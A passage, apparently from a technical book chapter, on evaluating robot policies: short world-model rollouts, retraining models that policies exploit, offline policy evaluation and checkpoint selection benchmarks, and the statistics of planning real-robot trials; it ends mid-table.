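The first term is large for short rollouts because their states still reflect the old policy. Each added step lowers this term by $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ and raises the second by $\varepsilon_{m'}$, so longer rollouts help only while $\gamma^k\varepsilon_\pi$ exceeds $\varepsilon_{m'}$. If $\gamma$ is 0.99 and the policy has changed by 2%, the best length is 69 steps for a model error of 1%, 11 steps for an error of 1.8%, and zero for an error of 2% or more. Under the first bound's worst-case assumption about generalisation, the model error always exceeds the policy change and the best length is always zero, so Janner and colleagues needed their measurements of how models generalise to justify using a model.

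On a simulated four-legged robot, MBPO needed 300,000 steps in the simulator to match the performance that a leading model-free method reached after 3 million. On a hopping robot, rollouts that lengthened from 1 to 15 steps during training worked best, and one-step rollouts kept much of the benefit. Rollouts of 200 steps did worse even though the learned model was still fairly accurate at that length, and at 500 steps the policy couldn't learn effectively. The trained hopping policy's returns in the learned model correlated closely with its returns in the simulator, and across the tasks the model tended to underestimate the simulator returns. MBPO also uses an ensemble and collects fresh data throughout training, so its results can't be attributed to short rollouts alone.

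The best rollout length can vary from state to state. *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (2024) extends MBPO by estimating where the model is reliable and adapting the rollouts accordingly. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), practical versions may train on 5 to 20 generated steps for each real one, but they still need the real steps to keep model bias in check.

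Short rollouts are harder to use when the only reward is for success at the end of the task, because most of them stop before then. WoVR (Jiang et al.) addresses this by starting some rollouts just before the point where the policy typically fails, such as the moment before a grasp. The world model receives the first frame of the episode and the last four frames before that point, so it doesn't have to generate the whole approach. Without these starts, average success on two LIBERO suites fell from 82.5% to 79.7%.

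Limiting the length of rollouts does not prevent sudden errors, such as a box teleporting into the robot's hand, because these can occur in the first generated frames.

### Retraining on the policy's own runs

Retraining the world model removes its error where the policy has exploited it, whereas the remedies so far leave the error in place and try to keep the policy from exploiting it. In the example, training ended at $\theta = 2$ with a score of 90% and a real success rate of 50%. Suppose the developer runs this policy on the robot and retrains the model on the old and new recordings together, and the bias becomes 0.1 times the squared distance to the nearest recorded speed. The highest score is now 80%, at $\theta = 1$, where the real success rate is also highest. Recording at $\theta = 1$ and retraining again removes the remaining bias there, and the score falls to the real success rate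 of 70%.

The old recordings have to stay in the training set. If the developer kept only the new ones, the model would be exact at $\theta = 2$ and wrong at $\theta = 0$, where the score would now be 90%. Training would return the policy to its starting point, $\theta = 0$, and the next round would send it to $\theta = 2$ again.

Jiang and colleagues tested whether the policy's own runs are more useful than additional runs of the starting policy. The table shows average success rates on two LIBERO suites, where the starting policy succeeded 50% of the time.

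| Runs used to train the world model | Success after training |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the starting policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the starting policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the starting policy, 1,000 from the improved policy | 82.5% |

Another 1,000 runs of the starting policy added less than two points, while the same number from the improved policy added almost seven. Most of the improvement over the starting policy came without retraining, though that gain may depend heavily on the implementation. When Chen and colleagues reproduced WoVR without retraining, the policy reached 50% on the Object suite, compared with 76% for Jiang and colleagues' version.

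Each round fixes only the errors that the current policy has found, and the next policy may find others. That is why Amigo and colleagues needed seven rounds, and an eighth might still have found a new exploit. They also had an operator wearing a headset and motion sensors control the robot inside the world model to look for situations that the model predicted badly, and they collected more data in those situations.

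The method also requires running a policy that the developer expects to misbehave. That may be acceptable with a slow robot arm and a cardboard box, but a driving policy that has learned to exploit a model's mistakes about braking can't be tested on a public road.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues propose repairing the model without any new runs. In RENEW, a person compares two generated clips and chooses the one that looks more physically realistic. If $\ell(x)$ is the log-probability that the model assigns to the states in clip $x$, given its actions, the model's predicted chance that the person prefers $x$ to $y$ is

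$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\ell(y) - \ell(x)}}.$$

RENEW trains the world model to make the clips that people choose as more realistic more probable, so realistic transitions become more likely in later rollouts. People have to judge realism rather than success, because someone asked which clip shows the task done better might choose the one where the robot takes a shortcut through a wall. To save labels, RENEW takes most of its clips from states where the models in an ensemble disagree, so people will rarely be asked about an error that all the models share.

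The evidence so far comes from grid puzzles and simple control problems, with comparisons made by a program that knew the correct next state instead of by a person. In 10-by-10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons raised the share of correctly predicted transitions from 87.6% to 97.2%, but only to 93.2% when the clips came from random states. On the puzzle game Sokoban, RENEW improved the model, while random selection made it worse. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured the accuracy of the models, not the success of policies trained in them. Comparisons also carry much less information than recordings. A model trained from scratch needed about a million comparisons to reach an error similar to that of a model trained on 1,000 recorded transitions.

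## Choosing policies and hyperparameters from logged data

A team may have many recorded runs but no safe way to try out a new policy. Offline reinforcement learning trains policies from such recordings alone. The results depend heavily on hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate, network size and number of training steps. One dataset can therefore yield hundreds of policies of very different quality, and the team has to choose among them before running any of them on the real system.

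Paine, Paduraru and colleagues (2020), in *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, describe a workflow for this. The team trains a policy with each setting, computes a score for each policy from the logged data, and runs only the $k$ highest-scoring policies in reality. They measure the loss from this choice as

$$\text{regret@}k = \max_i J(\pi_i) - \max_{j \,\in\, \text{top } k} J(\pi_j),$$

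which is the value of the best candidate minus the value of the best one among the $k$ selected. With $k = 1$ this is the ordinary regret. A regret@5 near zero is good news only for a team that can afford enough real trials to find the best of five policies. The policy with the highest score may still be poor.

### Three estimators

Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's performance from data logged under other policies. The logs contain states $s_t$, actions $a_t$ and rewards $r_t$ from running a logging policy $\pi_b$.

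One approach is to learn a dynamics model, a world model that predicts physical quantities such as joint angles instead of camera frames. Zhang, Paine and colleagues (2021), in *Autoregressive Dynamics Models for Offline Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, draw a starting state from the logs, let the policy choose an action, sample the next state and reward $\hat r$ from the model, and continue for $H$ steps. The estimate is the average over $n$ rollouts:

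$$\hat J_{\text{model}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t\,\hat r_{t+1}^{(i)}.$$

This is the WorldGym loop without the images and the judge, and it has the same two errors, sampling noise and model bias.

Fitted Q evaluation (FQE) trains a network $Q(s,a)$, called a critic, to estimate the total reward the robot will receive if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then follows the policy $\pi$. The critic doesn't predict the next state.

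1. Draw a batch of logged transitions, each with a state $s$, an action $a$, a reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. Find the action $\pi(s')$ that the candidate policy would take in the next state.
3. Move $Q(s,a)$ towards the target $r + \gamma\,Q(s', \pi(s'))$.
4. Repeat many times (Paine and colleagues use 250,000 updates), then average $Q(s_0, \pi(s_0))$ over the logged starting states.

The second step is the weak point because the logs may not contain the candidate's action in that state. The critic then has to extrapolate the action's value, and that estimate becomes part of the target for earlier states. If each target is 0.1 too high and $\gamma$ is 0.99, the errors add up to $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, or 10. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the largest possible return is 100.

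Importance weighting uses only rewards that the real system produced. It gives more weight to logged runs that the candidate policy would have been likely to produce:

$$\hat J_{\text{IW}}(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\prod_{t=0}^{H-1}\frac{\pi(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}{\pi_b(a_t^{(i)} \mid s_t^{(i)})}\right)\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\gamma^t r_{t+1}^{(i)}.$$

This estimate is unbiased if the team knows the logging probabilities and the logging policy has some chance of taking every action the candidate might take. But it is noisy because the weight is a product over all the steps. Suppose a task has 40 steps with two possible actions each, and the logging policy chose between them at random. If a candidate picks the first action 60% of the time, 1,000 logged runs give about as precise an estimate as 200 real runs of the candidate. If it picks the first action 90% of the time, about 400 million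 logged runs are needed to match the precision of one real run.

Dividing by the sum of the importance weights instead of by $n$ makes the estimate steadier but slightly biased. If nobody recorded the logging probabilities, the team has to estimate them, which adds more bias. Doubly robust estimators combine importance weights with a critic, but Paine and colleagues expect little benefit from combining two poor estimates.

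### When candidates and evaluator share their data

Suppose a robot can pick up a part with any of twenty grips, each with a true success rate of 60%, and the logs contain 25 attempts with each. The grip with the best record will, on average, show a success rate of about 78% by luck. A policy trained on these logs will be biased toward that grip, and a dynamics model trained on them will predict that it succeeds about 78% of the time. This is the winner's curse again, but here the chance error is in the training data.

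Separate recordings would contain different lucky grips, so a model trained on them would give this policy an estimate that averages 60%. Separate data can't remove an error that both models would make whatever recordings they were trained on, as the refugee example showed. Setting data aside for evaluation also leaves less for training.

Another precaution is to rank policies by a lower confidence bound, $\hat J(\pi) - z\,\widehat{\mathrm{se}}(\pi)$, where $\widehat{\mathrm{se}}$ is the estimated standard error and $z$ sets the degree of caution. If one grip succeeded in 9 of 10 logged attempts and another in 160 of 200, the first has the higher success rate, 90% against 80%. But the lower ends of their 95% intervals (from Wilson's formula, which suits small samples) are 60% and 74%, so a cautious developer would choose the second. The bound protects against high estimates based on little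 data, but it can reject a good policy that behaves unusually. Like the uncertainty penalties in training, it misses errors that every refitted model repeats.

In *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Rigter (2022) trains the model to predict poor outcomes for actions outside a fixed dataset, so that policies don't exploit gaps in the data.

### 256 policies per task

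Paine and colleagues tested offline selection on ten simulated tasks, from simple control problems to a humanoid with 56 joints and camera input. For each task they trained 256 policies with three algorithms. Behaviour cloning (64 policies) copies the logged actions. CRR (128 policies) also copies them but gives more weight to actions that its critic rates highly. D4PG (64 policies) maximises the critic's value, with nothing to keep it close to the logs. They ran every policy for 100 episodes to measure its actual value.

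The critics learned during training overestimated the policies' values on every task, most for D4PG and least for behaviour cloning. On the humanoid tasks, D4PG appeared to produce the best policies but actually produced the worst. Training a new critic for each finished policy with FQE reduced the overestimates considerably, even though FQE used the same data as policy training. For behaviour cloning and CRR, the FQE ranking correlated above 0.9 with the true ranking on most tasks, and regret@5 was often close to zero. For D4PG on the humanoid tasks, the correlation remained low.

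FQE therefore worked best for policies that stayed close to the logged behaviour. It loses much of this accuracy when a developer mixes cautious and aggressive algorithms in one sweep, because the aggressive policies get the most inflated scores. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of how long buses should wait at stops, follows the workflow of Paine and colleagues but still takes the shortcut of selecting policies by the training critic's average value at the end of training.

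### The DOPE benchmark

Fu, Norouzi and colleagues (2021) compared more estimators in *Benchmarks for Deep Off-Policy Evaluation*, using a shared set of simulated tasks with 10 to 96 policies each. In the RL Unplugged part of their benchmark, DOPE, the logs cover each task broadly and the candidate policies were trained on those logs. In the D4RL part, the logs are often narrow and most of the candidates were not trained on them.

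The table gives medians over the nine RL Unplugged tasks. Regret is scaled so that choosing the best candidate gives 0 and choosing the worst gives 1.

| Estimator | Rank correlation | Regret@5 |
|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive dynamics model | 0.90 | 0.04 |
| FQE, predicting a distribution of returns | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| Feedforward dynamics model | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| FQE, predicting the average return | 0.70 | 0.30 |
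| Doubly robust | 0.55 | 0.30 |
| Importance weighting | −0.17 | 0.54 |

If the candidates' true values were evenly spread between worst and best, five policies picked at random would have a regret@5 of about 0.17. The candidates here aren't evenly spread, so this is only a rough baseline, but several of the estimators look no better than chance on the typical task.

The winning model came from Zhang and colleagues. A feedforward model predicts all parts of the next state at once and treats their errors as independent. If a robot's foot either slips or holds, such a model can combine the hip speed of a slip with the knee speed of a firm step. An autoregressive model predicts one quantity at a time, each given the ones before it:

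$$p(s' \mid s,a) = \prod_{i} p(s'_i \mid s, a, s'_1, \dots, s'_{i-1}).$$

Zhang and colleagues trained 48 versions of each kind of model on 80% of the data and kept the one that assigned the highest probability to the remaining 20%. One model can score every candidate policy for a task, whereas FQE needs a separate critic for each.

To test this selection method, they used all 96 versions to evaluate policies on four of the tasks. The versions that assigned the highest probability to held-out data generally gave accurate estimates, but among the rest, held-out probability was a poor predictor of accuracy. Even between the two best versions, the one with the higher probability could give worse estimates. On a task where an arm inserts a ball, the autoregressive model predicted held-out data much better than the feedforward model, yet its estimates had a rank correlation of −0.33 with the true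 values, compared with 0.06 for the feedforward model, and its regret@5 was 0.85.

A high rank correlation didn't guarantee a good choice of policy. On the humanoid running task, the autoregressive model had a rank correlation of 0.90 but a regret@5 of 0.32. It ranked the policies well overall but left the best ones out of its top five.

Fu and colleagues found that, of the two leading methods, the autoregressive model fails by giving all the policies similar values, while FQE fails by greatly overestimating poor ones. FQE's failure is worse for selection because a poor policy can then rank highest.

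The rank correlation was 0.69 on RL Unplugged but only 0.25 on D4RL, where the results include no dynamics models. Importance weighting had the lowest median regret@1 on D4RL, at 0.18, compared with 0.24 for FQE, although FQE did best on average. For a simulated walker with the same eleven candidates, importance weighting had a regret of 0.02 with one set of logs and 0.74 with another, which came from random actions. An estimator that worked on last year's recordings may therefore not work on this year's.

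### Later comparisons

The 2021 ranking is now mainly of historical interest. *Variational Latent Branching Model for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) still treated autoregressive models as the state of the art among model-based methods and compared its own model with an ensemble of ten. *Trajectory World Models for Heterogeneous Environments* (2025) named energy-based transition models, published in 2024, as the best method on DOPE. *STITCH-OPE* (2025) generates trajectories with a diffusion model. It uses ten candidate policies per task, and regret@1 is one of its measures.

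The original ranking also partly reflects the candidate policies that Fu and colleagues chose. *Towards Assessing and Benchmarking Risk-Return Tradeoff of Off-Policy Evaluation* (2023) objects that DOPE takes its candidates from different stages of a single training run and adds no randomness to their actions. This criticism fits the D4RL walking and running tasks better than RL Unplugged, where the candidates come from four training algorithms. Importance weighting and doubly robust estimates became more accurate with more varied and random policies. Random policies overlap more with the logged data, so their importance weights are less extreme.

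DOPE also supplies joint positions and velocities, so its dynamics models don't have to generate images. Paine and colleagues had avoided dynamics models because learning one from pixels was difficult. Video world models have since made that practical, but the high scores on DOPE are not evidence that video models rank policies well.

### Evaluators with settings of their own

FQE requires choosing a network size, a learning rate and a number of updates. Paine and colleagues used default values and left open how to choose them. *Dynamics Models for Offline Hyperparameter Selection in Real-World RL* (2026) uses a much simpler evaluator to choose settings for an agent that will keep learning on the real system. Its model predicts what happens next from the $k$ most similar logged transitions, but someone still has to choose $k$.

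Zhang and Jiang (2021), in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call this a "chicken-and-egg situation", since tuning the policies requires an evaluator that itself needs tuning. They use the value functions that many training algorithms produce alongside a policy. The best possible policy's value function satisfies the Bellman equation, in which an action's value equals its average reward plus the discounted value of the best next action. A developer could therefore try to choose the candidate value function $Q$ that violates this equation least.

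Averaging the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and the target $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$ over the logged transitions is the obvious way to measure the violation, but it can favour the wrong function when outcomes are random. Suppose a grasp holds half the time, and the robot then receives a reward of 1 if it held and 0 if it slipped. With $\gamma = 1$, the correct values are 0.5 before the grasp, 1 after it holds and 0 after it slips. The correct value before the grasp always differs from its target by 0.5, and the later values match their targets, so the squared errors in each run add up to 0.25. A function with the values 0.5, 0.75 and 0.25 gives the wrong value after both outcomes, but its squared errors add up to only 0.125.

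The Batch Value-Function Tournament (BVFT) solves this by averaging the targets before comparing them with $Q$. For each pair of candidates $Q_i$ and $Q_j$, it puts two logged transitions in the same group if $Q_i$ gives them the same value and $Q_j$ does too, after rounding. Let $\bar y_{ij}(s,a)$ be the average target under $Q_i$ in the group that contains $(s,a)$. Each candidate's loss comes from its worst pairing,

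$$L(Q_i) = \max_j \sqrt{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(s,a)\in D}\big(Q_i(s,a) - \bar y_{ij}(s,a)\big)^2},$$

where $D$ is the logged dataset, and the lowest loss wins. In the example, the average target before the grasp is 0.5 under both functions, so that error disappears. The correct function now has a loss of zero, while the other is still wrong after the grasp.

The degree of rounding must also be chosen. Very fine rounding puts every transition in its own group, which reduces the method to the naive one, while very coarse rounding groups unlike situations together. Both mistakes raise the loss, so Zhang and Jiang try several degrees and keep the one with the lowest loss.

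On Atari games and other tasks with a few discrete actions, BVFT sometimes needed a twentieth of the data that selection with FQE did. It did worse on tasks with continuous actions, where the critics from training were often far from the optimal values. For these tasks, Zhang and Jiang refit the value of each policy with several off-policy estimators and used a variant of BVFT to choose among the results. Many current robot policies only imitate demonstrations and have no value function, so BVFT can't compare them without such refitting. *Model Selection for Off-Policy Evaluation via Bellman Tournaments* (2026) continues the work on choosing evaluators.

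### How much data selection needs

Liu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) prove in *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* that choosing the best policy is, in the worst case, no easier than evaluating all the candidates.

Selecting a policy never needs much more data than evaluating one. If every estimate is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the truth, the policy with the highest estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. The data needed to make all the estimates this accurate at once grows only in proportion to the logarithm of the number of candidates.

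For the other direction, suppose an algorithm could reliably pick the better of two policies from very little data. To measure a policy's unknown success rate, add a first step to the task that offers a choice between ending with a known reward and continuing with the policy. If the known reward is 0.5 and the algorithm picks continuing, the success rate is above 50%, and the next comparison can use 0.75. Seven such comparisons find the rate to within one percentage point. The algorithm could therefore also evaluate policies from very little data, but earlier work had shown that evaluation can require an extremely large amount.

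Liu and colleagues show that some tasks with $A$ possible actions and $H$ steps require at least roughly $A^{H-1}/\varepsilon^2$ logged episodes. For two actions and 40 steps, $A^{H-1}$ alone is about 550 billion. Real problems are usually easier. If all candidates are equally good, any choice is right, even if their value is hard to measure. FQE also needs far less data when the logs cover the behaviour of every candidate and the network can represent their values.

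Ordinary datasets don't always meet those conditions. Liu and colleagues trained 90 policies on Atari data with different settings, but FQE estimates from five datasets ranked them poorly. Their own method looks for violations of the Bellman equation, as BVFT does, and sets its hyperparameters by cross-validation. It requires stricter conditions than FQE but can need less data when they hold.

### Planning that collapses without warning

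In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection in RSSM World Models*, Smolyanskiy and Shock (2026) looked for a measure, computed from logged data, that they could use to choose among checkpoints of a world model. They trained the model on 872 episodes of people piloting a simulated lunar lander. At each of 100 checkpoints, they used the cross-entropy method to plan with the model and measured the average return over 20 landings, where a return above 200 counts as a perfect landing.

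In one run, the smoothed return rose to 153 and then collapsed, while the model's error on held-out data kept falling. Of eight runs that differed only in their random seed, five collapsed. With one seed, the run collapsed on one type of graphics card, ending at −32, but not on another, where it ended at 158.

In an earlier version of the paper, Smolyanskiy and Shock claimed that a new measure, based on how much of the predicted reward depends on observable quantities, could be used to pick good checkpoints. The claim rested on a single run, in which the measure's correlation with the return was −0.71. Across further runs the correlation ranged from −0.71 to 0.79, and they withdrew the claim.

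They then screened 108 summaries of the logged data and the model (27 measures, each summarised in four ways) on 17 training runs. The best summary had a correlation of 0.82 with how planning turned out, but the best of 108 can reach a high correlation by luck, and none passed a test that allowed for this. On 12 new runs, the best summary's correlation was between −0.17 and −0.09, so the search for a selection measure had itself suffered from the winner's curse.

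Smolyanskiy and Shock suggest that such measures fail because they test the model on recorded states or in short rollouts from them, while the collapse develops over hundreds of steps under the planner's own actions. Their evidence comes mainly from one task, and none of the eight runs collapsed on a second task, a simulated reaching arm. Smolyanskiy and Shock recommend running a small number of tests in the actual environment, and *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies how to allocate such tests among policies trained offline with different settings.

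Choosing policies by testing them in the environment can also produce selection errors. Smolyanskiy and Shock also trained one policy inside the world model and another directly in the simulator. They tested 20 checkpoints of each on the same 100 landings and chose the best, which scored 217 for the first policy and 193 for the second. On 100 new landings, the chosen checkpoints scored 190 and 184, so most of the first policy's apparent 24-point lead had come from selection.

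### Scoring checkpoints on successful demonstrations

Developers often choose the checkpoint of an imitation-learned policy that has the lowest error on held-out demonstrations. In *RACE*, Kim, Nah and Lee (2026) point out two problems with this. The average error measures only the size of deviations from a demonstration, although some are harmless and others ruin the task. Also, after a serious deviation, the robot would no longer be in the situations shown in the rest of the demonstration.

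RACE scores a checkpoint on a fixed set of successful runs without any rollouts. At each recorded observation it measures the distance $\delta$ between the policy's proposed actions and the recorded ones. It compares this distance with a threshold $\eta$, which depends on how much the successful runs differ from each other in similar situations. The threshold is loose where the arm moves through open space and tight where it has to place something precisely. The score for a group of actions, such as the movements of one hand, is

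$$w = \exp\!\left(-\max\!\left(\frac{\delta}{\eta} - 1,\; 0\right)\right),$$

so deviations within the threshold cost nothing. RACE combines the groups into one score $p_t$ per step, with more influence for the worst group, and multiplies these scores along the run. The result for a run of $T$ steps is

$$S = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\prod_{u=1}^{t}p_u.$$

Suppose a policy with one action group makes a single deviation of twice the threshold in a 40-step run. The score is 0.53 if the deviation happens at step 11 and 0.84 if it happens at step 31. A plain average of the step scores would be 0.98 in both cases.

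Kim and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated two-handed tasks, with ten training runs per task and twelve checkpoints per run. They measured each checkpoint's true success rate with 200 rollouts. Regret again ranges from 0 for the best checkpoint to 1 for the worst.

| Score on held-out demonstrations | Rank correlation | Best checkpoint in top three | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE | 0.83 | 75% | 0.08 |
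| Distance from the range of expert actions | 0.60 | 54% | 0.15 |
| Training loss on held-out data | 0.52 | 59% | 0.24 |
| Squared action error | −0.22 | 8% | 0.50 |

The intervals are wide because there are only eight tasks, and the regret intervals for RACE and the held-out training loss overlap. A box-packing experiment shows more directly what RACE adds. Kim and colleagues disturbed a trained policy either slightly at every step or strongly at critical moments, such as aligning the lid. The average action error changed by 2.5% in both cases. The slight disturbances lowered the success rate by 4 points and the RACE score by 1%, while the strong ones lowered the success rate by 40 points and the RACE score by 53%.

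They also ran 1,800 trials on a real robot arm, covering two kinds of policy, three tasks and ten checkpoints, with 30 trials for each combination. The RACE rankings agreed with real success better than the alternatives did. For one kind of policy, the held-out training loss tended to rank the checkpoints in reverse. With 30 trials, each measured success rate has a standard error of up to nine percentage points, so the trials can't establish which of several good checkpoints is best.

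The real-robot results also use scoring settings specific to each task. In simulation, using the same settings for every task lowered rank correlation from 0.80 to 0.69 and raised regret from 0.09 to 0.14. A team that tuned the settings against real success rates would have to run the trials that RACE is meant to avoid.

RACE has no world model for a policy to exploit, but it can't show whether a policy would recover from its own mistakes. Kim and colleagues say that RACE ranks checkpoints but doesn't estimate their success rates, and that the selected checkpoints still need real trials.

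## Confirming a shortlist with real trials

World-model scores and logged data can reduce hundreds of candidates to a few, but a team needs real trials to measure how well those few work on the robot. It can usually run only tens or hundreds of trials, so it has to plan them carefully.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the candidates. Save the weights, software and settings of every policy on the shortlist, and add the policy currently in use as a reference.
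2. Write down the test conditions, the success rule, the time limit, the number of trials and the comparisons of interest.
3. Draw starting states from the intended conditions, leaving out any that played a part in training or selection.
4. Put the policies in a new random order for each starting state, and hide their identities from the people who reset the scene and judge the result.
5. Run every planned trial.
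6. Report the result of every candidate, along with any trials that the team discarded and why.

A team at the Toyota Research Institute used this kind of design in *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025). Large behavior models are robot policies trained on demonstrations of many tasks, here more than 500. The team ran 1,800 real trials to compare them with policies trained on a single task, with 50 trials per policy for each task and test condition.

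In each bundle of trials, every policy ran once from the same starting state, in random order, before the operator moved on to the next bundle. Any change in the light during the afternoon would therefore affect all the policies. To restore a scene, the operator moved the objects until the live camera picture matched the desired image laid over it. The operator did not know which policy was running, since someone who knew and hoped for a certain result might place the objects a little more favourably or wait a little longer before declaring a failure.

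Operators also answered yes-or-no questions about each trial, such as whether the robot had grasped the apple. Other people then checked about 27% of nearly 2,700 trials, a total that includes some from earlier rounds. They disagreed with the recorded success or failure in 2.3% of cases.

The written rule should include the time limit because it can change a success rate considerably. When the Toyota team tested turning a mug upright, the success rate was higher on the real robot than in a physics simulator. The simulator stopped each run at a fixed time, whereas the real robot's operator decided when to stop. When the researchers applied the simulator's limit to the real recordings, the real success rate dropped to a similarly low level.

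### How many trials a comparison needs

Suppose a policy succeeds in 32 of 40 trials. For an observed rate $\hat p$ over $n$ trials, Wilson's 95% interval is

$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}}, \qquad z = 1.96,$$

which here runs from 65% to 90%. The policy might fail one time in ten or one time in three. Even a policy with no failures in 40 trials could have a true failure rate of about 7%, so a test of this size can't rule out rare failures.

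Comparing two policies takes more trials because both results are noisy. For true rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of trials per policy is roughly

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}.$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of finding a difference between equal policies to 5%. The 0.84 gives the test 80% power, or an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. The table assumes two minutes per trial.

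| True success rates | Trials per policy | Robot time for both |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 80% | 36 | 2.4 hours |
| 60% and 80% | 79 | 5 hours |
| 70% and 80% | 290 | 19 hours |
| 75% and 80% | 1,090 | 73 hours |

Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of trials needed. Checkpoints from one training run typically differ by gaps as small as those in the last two rows, and few laboratories run the number of trials shown there. The Toyota team warns that many robotics papers may be "measuring statistical noise" because they run too few trials.

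Choosing a policy takes much less evidence than proving that it is better. Suppose two policies have true success rates of 80% and 70%, and each gets 40 trials. A team that picks the one with more successes will choose the better policy about 85% of the time, but the difference will be statistically significant less than one time in five. If the two policies cost the same to deploy, the team should take the one with more successes and report that the comparison was inconclusive.

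Running both policies from the same starting states reduces the number of real trials needed, just as it reduces noise in simulated comparisons. In *Sharing Corrections across Tasks*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of a policy on the same 400 simulated scenes. One succeeded in 299 and the other in 277. Their outcomes differed in 104 scenes (26%), but would have differed in about 40% of pairs if the two versions had run on unrelated scenes. Matching the scenes reduced the variance of the difference in success rates by about a third, and would reduce the number of trials needed by the same proportion.

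### Several comparisons at once

Five policies form ten pairs. If all five are equally good and the team tests every pair at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false difference is about 29%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% level by the number of tests, so each pair is tested at 0.5%. Separating 70% from 80% then takes about 490 trials per policy instead of 290. If the team only wants to know whether any of four new policies differs from the current one, it needs four tests and about 410 trials per policy. This smaller number of trials is a reason to name the comparisons before the trials begin.

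The Toyota team says it applied this correction to the policies within each task but not across tasks, which kept the tests from becoming too strict. But with 16 simulated tasks, the chance of finding a false difference on at least one could be as high as 56%, even if the policies were equally good.

The correction is unnecessary when a claim requires success in every test. In *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025) asked whether one policy was better than another on all three tasks. They tested each task at the 1% level and reported a total error of at most 3%, but the error is at most 1%. If the claim is false, the policy is no better on at least one task, and the test on that task has at most a 1% chance of wrongly passing it.

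### How long the shortlist should be

A longer shortlist gives more protection against a world model that ranks the wrong policy first, but leaves fewer real trials for each candidate. Suppose the world model has scored the fifty checkpoints from the earlier examples with unlimited rollouts. The team then divides 200 real trials equally among the highest-scoring checkpoints and deploys the one with the best real result. The table gives the average true success rate of the deployed policy, to the nearest half point, for the two evaluators compared earlier, one with bell-curve biases and one with rare, large errors.

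| Shortlist | Trials each | Bell-curve biases | Rare, large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 66.5% | 64% |
| 2 | 100 | 67.5% | 68.5% |
| 5 | 40 | 67.5% | 69.5% |
| 10 | 20 | 66.5% | 68% |
| 20 | 10 | 65% | 65.5% |

When the world model's biases follow a bell curve, a shortlist of two to five adds only about one point. When errors are rare but large, a shortlist of five adds more than five points, because 40 trials usually expose a policy with a falsely perfect score. With a shortlist of twenty, noise in the real results removes most of the benefit, and if the biases follow a bell curve, the team would do better to use the world model's first choice.

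These figures assume that the candidates' errors are unrelated. If the top five are neighbouring checkpoints of a policy trained inside the world model, all five may rely on the same exploit. A shortlist drawn from different training runs protects better against this.

The best choice can also depend on how many policies the team can try. Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2022), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, call this number the online evaluation budget. If a training method produced $N$ policies with real values $V_1 \le \dots \le V_N$, and the team tries $B$ of them at random and keeps the best, its average result is

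$$\sum_{i=B}^{N} \frac{\binom{i-1}{B-1}}{\binom{N}{B}}\,V_i,$$

where the fraction is the chance that policy $i$ is the best of those drawn. The table compares behaviour cloning with CQL, an offline reinforcement learning algorithm, on a simulated hopping robot.

| Policies tried | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 1,794 | 2,057 | 2,179 | – | – | – |
| CQL | 1,773 | 1,954 | 2,072 | 2,161 | 2,391 | 2,832 |

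Behaviour cloning had only three settings, and the best of them still beats the average result of trying four CQL policies. CQL is clearly better when 30 policies can be tried. Reporting only the best of 30 policies would therefore lead a team that can try only three to choose the wrong method.

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov measure their budget by the number of policies run and treat each policy's real value as known after it runs, so they don't account for the error from running too few trials per policy. They also found that choosing policies at random can compete with offline selection methods when the budget is small. A team can check whether its world model does better than random selection by adding one or two randomly chosen candidates to the shortlist.

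### Screening in stages

Dividing the trials equally wastes many of them on candidates that are clearly poor. Successive halving avoids this by dropping the worse half after each round and doubling the trials for the rest. With eight candidates and 240 trials, each candidate first gets 10 trials, the best four get 20 more, and the best two get another 40. The finalists end with 70 trials each, instead of the 30 they would get under equal division. However, a good policy may be dropped if it has bad luck in its first ten trials.

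Huang and colleagues used a similar method to choose among 181 checkpoints of an action editor, a small network that corrects the movements of a frozen robot policy. They ran all the tests in the RoboTwin simulator. They first tested every checkpoint on 20 scenes of one task, hanging up a mug, and kept 32. They extended the tests of those 32 to 50 scenes of that task and 50 of another, and kept six. They then extended the tests of the six finalists to 100 scenes of each of four tasks. The search took 7,980 runs, whereas testing every checkpoint on all 400 scenes would have taken 72,400.

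The first stage was a coarse filter. With 20 scenes, a success rate of 75% has a standard error of almost 10 percentage points. A checkpoint that was weak with mugs but excellent at the other three tasks was also unlikely to advance. Later stages reused the scenes from earlier ones, so luck in the first stage carried over into the final score. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the finalists' scores are not independent of the selection.

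They later ran three of the finalists again on 200 scenes per task, together with the original policy without an editor.

| Policy | Score in the final stage | Score on 200 scenes per task |
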